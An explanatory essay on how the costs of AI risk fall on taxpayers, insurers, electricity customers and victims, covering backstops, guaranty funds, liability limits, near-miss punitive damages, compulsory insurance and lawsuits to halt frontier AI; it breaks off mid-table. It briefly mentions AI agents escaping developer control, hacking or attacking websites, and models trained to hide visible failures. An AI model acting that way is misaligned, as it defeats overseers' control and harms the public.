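A public backstop is a promise or expectation that the state will cover private losses. Federal deposit insurance is a written guarantee that sets out in advance who will receive how much if a bank fails, and banks pay for the cover. Other backstops are only expected and have no written terms. Before 2008, investors lent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at low interest rates because they assumed the American government would never let the companies fail. The government had created the two mortgage companies but did not formally guarantee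 them. In September 2008 it took control of both and protected their lenders.

Recessions also cost public money, since tax revenue falls and more people claim unemployment benefits. The benefits go to workers, not to AI companies' lenders, so the prospect of this spending does not make lenders less careful.

An expected rescue affects decisions before anything fails. Suppose a company could borrow $10 billion to build a data center that has a 90% chance of bringing in $10.5 billion and otherwise brings in $4 billion. The project would bring in $9.85 billion on average, a loss of $150 million. Lenders who don't expect a rescue would need to charge about $667 million in interest to break even on average. The project can earn at most $500 million more than the amount borrowed, so the company doesn't build.

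If lenders think there is a 50% chance that the government would repay their $10 billion after a failure, they need only about $333 million in interest. The company now builds and gains $150 million on average, while taxpayers lose $300 million on average. The $150 million difference is wasted. The company would build even if the government never intended to help, because the interest lenders require depends on what they believe the government will do.

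Lenders to the weaker AI companies do not seem confident of a rescue. If they were, insurance against a default by CoreWeave would not cost about 12% of the insured debt a year. Low prices for insurance on Amazon's or Alphabet's debt are harder to interpret, since these companies could probably repay their debts without help.

### The dispute over OpenAI's financing

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described the same effect on borrowing at a Wall Street Journal conference on November 5, 2025. She said the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help finance its computing. She said a government guarantee could lower its borrowing costs and let it borrow more against each dollar of equity. OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and its annualized revenue was about $20 billion.

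Within hours Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its commitments, and that the word had muddied her point about government and industry working together. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier companies, so if one failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He added that the company had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

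OpenAI had also asked the White House in October to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. A tax credit divides losses differently from a guarantee. On a $10 billion data center, the public would pay $3.5 billion whether or not the project succeeded, and the owners could still lose the other $6.5 billion. A guarantee costs the public nothing if the project succeeds and the most if it fails badly, so it encourages risky projects more than a tax credit does.

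Sacks's reasoning covers the failure of one lab, but not a collapse in funding for all of them, when no rival could take over. Later that month he wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. Governments have often justified rescues as a way to avoid a recession, though Sacks was not offering help.

Some federal support has gone to the AI industry's power supply. On November 18, 2025, the Department of Energy announced a $1 billion loan to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island. Taxpayers would lose money if the borrower could not repay, but Microsoft had agreed to buy the reactor's output for 20 years, which makes default less likely. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a year later, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, said its staff had begun modelling AI scenarios, including one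 in which AI disappoints.

### Life insurers and the state funds behind them

Some private loans already have an indirect written backstop. In August 2026, Dayen argued in The American Prospect that taxpayers could end up paying for bad AI loans through life insurance. Private equity firms own life insurers with at least $1.5 trillion in assets, and invest much of the money in private credit, loans that do not trade on public markets. Dayen drew on *Private Credit's State Backstop* (Granato and Drall, 2026), a law article about insurers that private equity firms have bought.

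Insurers collect premiums decades before they pay claims, so they are well suited to own long loans that are hard to sell. Granato and Drall accept this but worry that one firm may control the fund that makes a loan, the company that borrows the money and the insurer that buys the loan. Such a firm has a reason to favor its fund over its insurer. The fund's investors are large institutions that watch their money closely and might invest again, while the insurer's money comes from thousands of households that rarely check how it is invested, partly because a state guarantee protects them.

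The guarantee comes from state guaranty funds, which protect policyholders when an insurer fails. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026), Granato and Drall explain how they work. Imagine an insurer with $100 billion in assets that owes policyholders $95 billion, and then loses $12 billion on its loans:

1. The state regulator takes over the insurer. The private equity owner loses its $5 billion stake but keeps the fees it has already collected.
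2. The insurer is $7 billion short. The guaranty funds protect each policyholder only up to a limit, often around $300,000, so people with larger policies lose perhaps $1 billion.
3. The funds bill surviving life insurers for the other $6 billion, in proportion to their premiums.
4. In most states, those insurers subtract what they paid from their state taxes over five to ten years. Taxpayers end up bearing almost the whole $6 billion.

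The surviving insurers pay according to their size, however carefully they invested. Some may respond by selling less insurance. *Insurance Guaranty Funds* (Abramson, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) reports that well-capitalized property insurers cut back in states where other insurers had failed, partly to reduce their share of the bill.

Dayen describes the mechanism correctly but overstates parts of it. He writes that guaranty funds pay all of a failed insurer's obligations, which ignores the limits on what they pay. He counts 44 states with tax credits, while the host of the Capitol Forum call counted 40. He says insurers' money "invariably" goes into underperforming loans. His evidence is that in 2024, private equity-owned insurers put 49.5% of new investment into privately placed instruments, compared with about 14% at other life insurers. That is a large difference, but private loans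 to strong companies can be safe, and half of the new money went elsewhere.

Dayen also reports an estimate by Granato and Drall that default rates above 15% on private loans could make insurers insolvent. The threshold depends heavily on the insurer. If an insurer's own capital is a fraction k of its assets, it holds a fraction w of those assets in private loans, and it loses a fraction L of each loan that defaults, the default rate that wipes out its capital is

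d = k / (wL).

For the insurer in the example, k is 5%. If half of its assets were private loans and it lost 60% on each default, d would be about 17%. If only a fifth were private loans, d would be about 42%. The estimate is therefore plausible for the heaviest investors in private credit but would be too low for a typical insurer.

*Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency* (Powell and Morris, 2026), a white paper for the law and economics think tank ICLE, found no link between insurers' private credit holdings and their risk of insolvency. It puts private credit at roughly 6% of life insurers' $9.9 trillion in general assets, or about $590 billion. The 6% estimate is compatible with the 49.5% figure because it covers all life insurers, uses a narrower definition and includes investments made long ago. But the paper's model is based on past insolvencies, so it can reveal little about a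 new danger. Granato points out that the guaranty system has not yet had to handle the failure of a major insurer, because the federal government rescued AIG in 2008.

The evidence that firms unload bad loans on their insurers is suggestive. In Drall's main example, Blue Owl sold loans to its affiliated insurer, Kuvare, for 99 cents on the dollar in early 2026. Shares in a listed Blue Owl fund with nearly the same loans were trading at a 20% discount, so Drall infers that the loans were worth 80 cents. But if the fund had a dollar of debt for each dollar of equity, as is typical, a 20% discount on its shares would imply only a 10% discount on its loans. A broader study Drall cites found that insurers paid just 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points more when buying from an affiliate. Granato himself calls the extent of the problem "endlessly empirically contestable".

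The rating agency KBRA objects that guaranty funds are a last resort, not a standing taxpayer guarantee for private credit. KBRA earns fees for rating debt, so it has an interest in the argument, but it is right that taxpayers pay only after an insurer fails. Insurers still have an incentive to take risks before then, because policyholders who feel protected do not demand safer investments.

The link to AI is the least certain part of Dayen's case. The Federal Reserve lists life insurers among the holders of the riskier data center debt, but how much they hold is unclear. Insurance Business' *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* reports that state regulators are reviewing how they rely on rating agencies, which directly affects insurers that hold debt for unfinished data centers. Granato and Drall would go further by charging insurers in advance, with a higher charge for assets that are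 hard to value, and by making the parent company pay part of the cost after an insurer fails. The parent would then have a stronger reason to keep the insurer safe, because it could lose more than its stake.

### How an AI bust could spread

Falling AI shares would mainly hurt the people who own them. A financial crisis would require several more steps:

1. A large AI company misses its revenue forecasts. Suppliers that own part of it, and count on its orders, lose value too.
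2. Companies that borrowed to build data centers cannot replace their old loans with new ones. Their lenders try to sell chips and buildings when few people want them.
3. Funds that borrowed to buy AI shares or loans have to sell other assets to repay what they owe, which lowers prices across the market.
4. Banks that lent to these funds lose money and lend less to businesses that have nothing to do with AI.
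5. Those businesses cut jobs. The government either rescues lenders or pays the costs of a deeper recession.

*Brace for Impact*, a report by the Open Markets Institute and Americans for Financial Reform, argues that weaknesses in the financial system and the wider economy could turn an AI crash into the next financial crisis. It describes the AI bubble as "unique in recent history in its size, scope, and risk" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow*).

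The growth of borrowing supports this concern. The economists Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, cited in Asia Times (2025), found in a long-run history that asset bubbles threaten financial stability most when credit is also growing quickly. Lichtenberg reports that by October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, about five times the total for 2023.

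Furman thinks another crisis like 2008 is unlikely, partly because the rest of the system can absorb investors' losses. Banks have more capital than in 2007, and American household debt has fallen from about 98% of GDP at its 2008 peak to 66%. He also estimates that households did not raise their spending much as share prices climbed, so they would not have to cut it drastically if prices fell.

One point of difference is leverage, meaning how much of an investment is paid for with borrowed money. Furman's argument relies on the low leverage of the funds that make many private loans. In the earlier example of a $10 billion data center that sold for $4 billion, the lenders had put in $8 billion and lost half of it. If such a fund had made that loan with $4 billion of its own and $4 billion from a bank, its investors would have lost everything and the bank would have recovered all its money.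 The bank would have lost money only if the data center's value had fallen by more than 60%.

Other investors have borrowed more. The insurer in the previous example owed policyholders $19 for each dollar of its own capital. In May the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) placed leverage at the largest life insurers in the top quarter of its historical range. According to *美联储重磅报告* (Fan, 2026), the November edition showed that insurers' leverage was still high and that hedge fund leverage had reached its highest level since records began in 2013. Dayen reports that Situational Awareness, an AI-focused hedge fund once worth as much as $45 billion, lost 67% in July 2026 and sold almost all of its shares to the trading firm Citadel Securities. No banking crisis followed, which supports Furman's argument, but several such funds failing at once would be a harder test of it.

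A second difference is how soon lenders can demand their money back. The overnight loans behind the 2008 crisis were dangerous because lenders could refuse to renew them. Furman thinks today's lenders have done much better at matching the length of their loans to the length of their own debts. Slok (2026) similarly argues that a pension fund with 20-year obligations is a better owner for a 20-year data center than a bank whose depositors can withdraw their money overnight.

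The chips inside the building wear out or become outdated much sooner. If a company borrows $8 billion against $10 billion of chips and repays it evenly over eight years, it still owes $6 billion after two. If newer chips have halved the value of the old ones by then, the collateral is worth $5 billion. An article on interest.co.nz warns of this danger and argues that the greater risk from the AI boom lies in credit markets, not the stock market.

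Life insurers' funding is also less permanent than it looks, because many policyholders can cash in their policies early. *Chicago Fed research points to systemic risk from private credit* cites Chicago Fed economists who warn that if many policyholders did this at once, insurers might struggle to sell their private loans. Some private credit funds already limit withdrawals, which prevents a rush to sell but leaves investors unable to get their money out.

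The nervousness that Furman finds reassuring also appears in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey from September and October, in which 87% of 23 market contacts named AI as a leading risk, up from 50% of 20 in the spring. But investors can know that AI is risky without knowing who would lose. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers and the funds and utilities that finance them. Seven technology companies have also promised more than $3 trillion in future leases, purchases and guarantees that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that a sell-off can get worse when investors cannot tell where the risk is.

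Investors can also underestimate the danger when their technology shares, infrastructure funds and property debt all depend on demand for AI. Chicago Booth describes a stress test of these hidden connections, though the results suggest that today's situation is not a repeat of the 2008–09 financial crisis.

Official assessments mostly place the danger outside the banks. The Federal Reserve called the banking system sound and resilient in November, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) finds that euro area banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could suffer through their links with other financial firms. According to Geng and Liu's *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (2026), the IMF concluded in October that an AI correction need not threaten financial stability by itself but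 could if weaknesses in financial markets amplified it. The IMF called for limits on leverage in AI and private credit.

The BIS was more alarmed in June, when it warned that the damage to credit markets could match that of 2008, according to *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (Constantin, 2026). This does not directly contradict Furman, because a severe credit slump could cause a recession even if no large bank failed. An AI bust would then most likely hurt the public through lost jobs and tax revenue, though a rescue of lenders would also be possible.

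### Power plants for data centers that may never open

Electricity customers can lose money even without a financial crisis. Suppose a data center developer asks the local utility for a large supply of power, and the utility builds power plants and lines to provide it. State regulators let the utility recover the cost from customers over several decades, along with a profit on its investment. If the data center never opens, or closes early, the utility still has to pay for the equipment. Unless the developer's contract covers the cost, the utility usually asks its other customers to pay.

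Shareholders of a utility in this position have a payoff similar to an option's. They earn more when the utility builds more, while customers bear much of the loss if it builds too much. Regulators can refuse to let the utility charge customers for wasteful spending, but they find it hard to call a plant wasteful after approving it. Most households cannot switch to another grid, so they depend on regulators to refuse the risk for them.

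Meta's Hyperion campus could leave electricity customers with losses. In August 2025 Louisiana regulators approved three gas power plants to supply it, at a cost of about $3.2 billion. Meta's electricity contract lasts 15 years, much longer than its initial four-year lease on the campus, but gas plants commonly run for 30 years or more. If the plants' fixed costs were $300 million a year and Meta left after year 15, someone would have to cover $4.5 billion over the next 15 years. Other companies might buy the power, but if AI demand had collapsed, households and local businesses would probably pay much of that cost.

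Customers can also pay before a data center opens. PJM, which runs the largest American power grid, uses auctions to pay power plants to be available in future years, based on forecasts of demand. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion for the year beginning in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the year beginning in June 2025. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the bill to existing and expected data centers. If an expected data center never opens, customers do not get back what they paid to have power available for it.

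Ohio has shifted some of this risk back to developers. In July 2025 its regulators required large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Requests for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some developers may have moved to states with looser rules, but the size of the fall suggests that many had requested power they were not sure they needed. This is unusually direct evidence that companies take less risk when they bear the losses themselves.

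In March 2026, major technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centers require. The pledge is voluntary, and state regulators still decide what households pay. Even a binding contract protects customers only if the company that signed it can pay. A developer with a single site could go bankrupt, leaving the utility with an unsecured claim. A utility can reduce this risk by requiring cash or a guarantee from a financially stronger company before it starts building.

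## Harm to the public that no investor has to pay for

Before a utility builds a power plant, it can demand cash from the data center developer. People who might be hurt by an AI model have no contract with its maker that lets them demand similar protection, and they can be hurt even when the investment succeeds. Making investors bear all their own losses would not solve this problem.

### A profitable plan that harms outsiders

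Suppose a company has 100 to invest, and its investors bear any loss of that money. As in the earlier examples, the cautious plan returns 120 for certain, a gain of 20. The bold plan now returns 300 half of the time and nothing otherwise, so investors gain 50 on average. But there is also a 5% chance that the bold plan succeeds and the company's product does 1,000 of damage to outsiders, so the expected harm is 50.

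When gains and losses to everyone are counted, the bold plan is worth nothing on average and the cautious plan is worth 20. Investors who pay for none of the harm still choose the bold plan, and a manager who had to share the investors' losses would choose it too.

Courts can change the choice only if they can collect enough.

| Most that victims can collect | Company's expected payment | Investors' average gain from the bold plan | Plan investors choose |
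|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | Bold |
| 300, all the company has | 15 | 35 | Bold |
| 600 | 30 | 20 | Either |
| 1,000, the full harm | 50 | 0 | Cautious |

The company is worth only 300 when the damage occurs, so investors would prefer the cautious plan only if victims collected more than twice the company's value. If the damage occurred when the plan had failed, victims would collect nothing.

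### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard analysis of people and firms that can cause more damage than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, so the accident is no worse for them financially than one that causes $30,000 of damage. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would not have to pay for most of that damage.

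Such a company may take on projects it should avoid, and it may also run them too carelessly. Suppose a safety test costs 12 and halves the chance of harm in the bold plan, from 5% to 2.5%. The test saves outsiders 25 on average, so it is worth the cost. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. But the test would save this company only 7.5, half of its expected payment of 15, so it skips the test.

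Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts expect the test, a company that skips it has an expected liability payment of 15, and one that runs it has no liability, so the company runs the test. Shavell shows that negligence generally gives companies with few assets a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. But negligence does less to discourage the activity itself. After paying for the test, investors still expect 38 from the bold plan and prefer it, although it is worth 13 to everyone combined and the cautious plan is worth 20.

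Limited liability makes the problem worse. If a billionaire owned the company and were personally liable for its debts, victims could collect the full 1,000 and the billionaire would choose the cautious plan. With limited liability, victims can collect only from the company's assets, which its owners can reduce by paying themselves dividends, running the risky activity through a subsidiary, or pledging assets to lenders. If lenders held collateral worth 200 of the company's 300, victims could collect at most 100 and the company's expected payment to them would fall from 15 to 5.

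Executives can still be liable for their own wrongdoing. In a complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold Altman personally liable for harm allegedly caused by his reckless conduct. Even a very rich executive could pay for only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe, but might care more about losing a personal fortune than about shareholders' losses.

Evidence from the oil and gas industry supports the theory. In a 2019 paper, the economist Judson Boomhower studied a Texas rule that made companies provide financial guarantees against the environmental damage they might leave behind. He found that small companies then caused less damage and produced less, while larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production.

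Companies that cannot pay for the harm they might cause also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, the person with $30,000 would spend 70% of the premium for $100,000 of cover on losses they would never have to pay themselves. For the bold plan, full cover would cost 50 at a fair price, and 35 of that would protect only the victims.

### How large a loss could a frontier lab pay for?

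Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concluded in late 2025 that a $20 billion bill would not bankrupt Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, but could plausibly bankrupt several AI startups. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise more money from investors. His paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses $20 billion as a benchmark because this is about the most insurance any company seems able to buy.

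With about $210 billion after its stock market listing, Anthropic could now pay such a bill, although it has promised much of this money to cloud companies. But a disaster that killed a million people would cause $10 trillion of harm at $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use when they assess safety rules. That is almost six times what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading, and its shares would probably collapse, leaving less for victims to collect.

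Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that once the damage is large enough to bankrupt a company, any further damage costs the company nothing. A rich lab therefore has a financial reason to prevent a $50 billion cyberattack, but no additional financial reason to limit a disaster's death toll to one million people rather than ten million.

Trout doubts that a shortage of assets is the main problem. He thinks Altman and Musk would behave much the same even if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He puts more weight on competition for market share, overconfident founders, and the fact that safety research benefits rivals who did not pay for it. If he is right, making companies able to pay for accidents would improve their decisions less than the worked example suggests.

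### What law and insurance cover now

No federal law in the United States sets out who must pay for harm caused by AI. Victims rely on general rules about negligence, defective products and public nuisance, and courts have decided few cases about frontier models. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, an amount Anthropic earned about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The law gives people harmed by a model no new right to compensation.

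The European Union goes further on ordinary injuries. A 2024 directive counts software as a product, so victims of a defective AI system do not have to prove its maker was careless. It gave member states until December 9, 2026 to adopt the rules. But in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, and victims entitled to compensation will still receive little if the company cannot pay.

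According to Trout, insurance probably covers most of the small harms AI has caused so far, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information. But he expects existing policies to exclude war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also cap the payout on any one claim. Insurers have started to exclude AI more generally. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. When a policy doesn't mention AI, courts tend to resolve ambiguous wording in the customer's favor, which gives insurers a reason to exclude AI explicitly.

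### Punitive damages for near misses

Courts cannot collect full compensation after a large enough catastrophe, but they could make companies pay more for smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes doing this through punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. One such accident would be an AI agent escaping its developer's control and doing minor damage before someone stopped it.

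The aim, as Weil explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for AI companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. In a simplified version, the punitive damages for each near miss would be

D = pU / q,

where p is the chance of a catastrophe, U is the part of its harm that victims could not collect, and q is the chance of a near miss.

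In the bold plan, p is 5% and U is 700, which is the harm of 1,000 minus the company's 300. Suppose the plan also has a 20% chance of a near miss that does 10 of damage while the company is worth 300. D is then 175, so the company expects to pay 35 in punitive damages, plus 2 in compensation for near misses and 15 after catastrophes. Investors now lose 2 on average, the same as society, so they choose the cautious plan.

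This works only if near misses are common enough. In this example, if the chance of a near miss were 5%, D would be 700, more than the company could pay. The company can pay the full charge only if the chance is at least about 12%. Weil acknowledges this limit in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, writing that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have no smaller case to punish first.

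A lab might also train its models to avoid the small, visible failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a potential problem. He would base punitive damages mainly on how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. Courts would then need to estimate that reduction and the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

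American law would probably have to change as well. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and the award in the example is 17.5 times. Legislatures could remove some of these obstacles, but not the constitutional limit. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil suggests that states could at least require courts to apply strict liability to certain kinds of AI harm, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness.

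Other scholars think tort law, the law on compensation for harm, should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that labs create risks for other people, and that it does not require officials to know in advance which precautions work best. But a regulator can require a precaution before anyone is hurt, which matters most for catastrophes that come without warning.

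### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims and charge companies for the risk before an accident. Weil's framework also includes it, with requirements that rise as models gain potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). Suppose the company in the example had to insure the 700 that victims could not otherwise collect. A fair premium would be 35, which would eliminate investors' average gain from the bold plan, so they would choose the cautious one.

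Whether insurance also makes the company more careful depends on what the insurer can see. If the insurer can check that the company has run the safety test, it can halve the premium, saving the company 17.5 on top of the 7.5 it saves on its own expected payment. The total of 25 is more than the test costs, so the company runs it. If the insurer can't check, the premium stays the same and the company skips the test. If the policy also covered the company's own 300, the company would have no financial reason to be careful. Shavell (2005) reaches the same general conclusion in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, and warns that these requirements can also keep out companies with few assets whose activities would have been worthwhile.

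Trout proposes a rule that would require only the few frontier developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including attacks on critical infrastructure and help with biological weapons. They could not use an insurer that they owned and that served only them, because it would have little reason to challenge its parent. He thinks a broader rule that required only about $100 million of cover and allowed many exclusions would achieve very little.

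The market would probably not supply $2 billion of such cover on its own. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6–10% of the amount insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and not to offer much more than $500 million. He therefore proposes encouraging AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening to make the insurance industry create a joint insurer if the companies refuse.

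Nuclear power offers a precedent for both arrangements. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint venture of insurance companies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Plant operators also formed a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Under limits set in 2024, an operator must carry $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators share the excess, up to a total of about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

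A similar pool for AI could pay victims more than any one lab is worth. If ten other labs each had to pay 70 after the disaster in the example, they would cover the 700 that the responsible lab could not. That lab would still lose only its own 300, so the pool would make it more careful only if the other labs could inspect it and insist on changes.

The American cap on nuclear liability also leaves victims at risk of not being fully compensated. The Japanese government estimates that dealing with the Fukushima disaster will cost more than 20 trillion yen, roughly ten times the American cap. After an American accident on that scale, Congress would have to decide whether taxpayers should pay the rest. Congress introduced the cap in 1957 partly to protect the public and partly to encourage the industry, because companies would not build reactors without it.

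The main objection to using this model for AI is that insurers don't know how to price the risk. A reactor may run for decades with much the same design, while a frontier lab can release several new models in a year. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue, based on the history of cyber insurance, that insurers would struggle to tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Trout replies that insurers could still require particular precautions, and that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage some risky activity. He reviewed other disasters and found that insurers have coped fairly well with dangers they recognized but could not measure precisely, and very badly with dangers they had not thought of.

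The proposed amounts are also small compared with the companies and the possible harm. At a 10% premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, only slightly more than Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. The cover would pay for 0.02% of a $10 trillion disaster. A premium this small would hardly affect a large lab's decisions. Most of the benefit would have to come from inspections and the insurer's power to refuse cover, which would make the insurer something like a private regulator.

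### The lawsuit to halt frontier AI

A court order can stop a dangerous activity before it does harm, so it works even against a company that could never pay for the damage. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court for an order to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

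The case rests on California's law against unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices the complaint calls unlawful:

- using AI systems to build better AI systems
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
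- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The nonprofits also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. They cite incidents in which AI agents attacked government websites, and warnings from the companies' own leaders, such as Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Those warnings make it hard for the companies to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, but they do not prove that any particular model is unsafe.

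California limits these suits to people who have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the nonprofits' argument may be enough to let the case proceed. It is harder to predict whether a judge would halt an entire field of research because of harm that has mostly not happened yet. No court had ruled on the claims by November 13.

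Other plaintiffs want narrower orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values. Those eight states also seek financial penalties over claims that ChatGPT coached users to harm themselves or others.

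In the worked example, an order that blocks only the bold plan leaves the company with the cautious one, which is worth 20 to everyone combined. Blocking both plans leaves society with nothing, which is no better on average than allowing the bold plan. A complete halt makes more sense if no cautious plan exists or if nobody can tell which plan a lab is following.

### The benefits that outsiders receive

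The example so far includes harm to outsiders but no benefits. Innovators usually capture little of the value they create, because competitors copy them and prices fall. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of new technology between 1948 and 2001, and that consumers received most of the rest. If AI follows this pattern, labs and their investors may have too little reason to take risks.

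Suppose investors in the example capture a fraction c of the value that each plan adds. The bold plan brings them 30 more than the cautious plan on average, so it creates 30/c more value in total. It is better for everyone combined if

30 / c > expected harm.

The expected harm is 50, so the bold plan is better whenever investors capture less than 60% of the value. If they capture 2%, the bold plan creates 1,500 more value than the cautious one, and the possible damage would have to rise from 1,000 to more than 30,000 for the cautious plan to be better.

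Full liability can do harm when investors capture only part of the value they create. If they capture half, the bold plan is worth 30 × 2 − 50 = 10 more to society than the cautious plan. But investors who had to pay for all the damage would expect to earn nothing from the bold plan and 20 from the cautious one, so they would choose the cautious one. Charging companies for harm works well only if they are also rewarded for the benefits they give away, for example through research subsidies.

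This is a strong reply to the claim that AI companies take too much risk, because it counters the argument's fourth premise, that outsiders' benefits do not make up for their losses. If the 100 in the example stands for the roughly $730 billion that the four largest hyperscalers planned to invest in 2026, damage of 30,000 is about $220 trillion. Judged purely by the average outcome in dollars, even a 5% chance of a disaster that killed a million people could be worth taking.

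But Nordhaus's figure is an average for the whole economy over half a century, while a lab is usually choosing whether to move faster. A cautious lab, or one of its rivals, would probably deliver many of the same benefits a little later. If outsiders lose only a tenth of the extra benefit through this delay, the bold plan's advantage, including the investors' 30, falls from 1,500 to 177, and damage of about 3,500 is enough to make the cautious plan better.

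Some of a lab's profit also comes from taking customers from rivals, which creates no new value. If most of the extra 30 came from this, dividing it by 2% would greatly exaggerate the public benefit. But new models sometimes enable a medical discovery that would otherwise have taken decades, and delaying those models does a lot of harm. Answering the question requires an estimate of what faster development adds, as well as the 2% figure.

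### How much risk is growth worth?

Stanford economist Charles Jones compares the benefits of growth with the risk of human extinction in his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his simplest model, AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can stop using the technology at any time and keep what it has gained.

People in the model initially value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. As they get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from further consumption. They should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches

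g / δ,

where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Here the ratio is 10% / 1%, or 10.

The result depends heavily on γ, the measure of risk aversion used earlier for fund managers.

| Value of γ | When to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every doubling of consumption is equally good) | After 40 years | 55 times higher | 33% |
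| 2 (each doubling is worth half as much as the last) | After about 4.5 years | 57% higher | About 4% |

Economists regard both values of γ as reasonable, so the model can support either a huge gamble or a short one. In both cases, the acceptable risk rises if AI also helps people live longer, because people are then risking years of life to gain more years. Someone who cared only about how long they lived would accept almost a 50% chance of immediate death in return for doubling their remaining years. The risk looks much worse to anyone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent.

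The model describes a society that chooses how much risk to take and bears all of it. It has no companies, so it cannot show whether labs choose more risk than the public would. It does show that the 2% figure is less decisive for existential risk than for ordinary accidents, because extra benefits are worth less to consumers as they get richer, while the loss from extinction keeps growing.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk could be justified, even without counting future generations. If people value their lives at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, which is more than annual US GDP per person. One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion, less than half of what the four largest hyperscalers planned to invest in 2026. Jones's conclusion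 assumes that the spending would reduce the risk substantially, which nobody has shown.

### What experts think the risk is

The most detailed recent estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a late-2025 survey of 272 AI experts. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing each other's reasoning. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 both if companies and governments added no new safeguards and if they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

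| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
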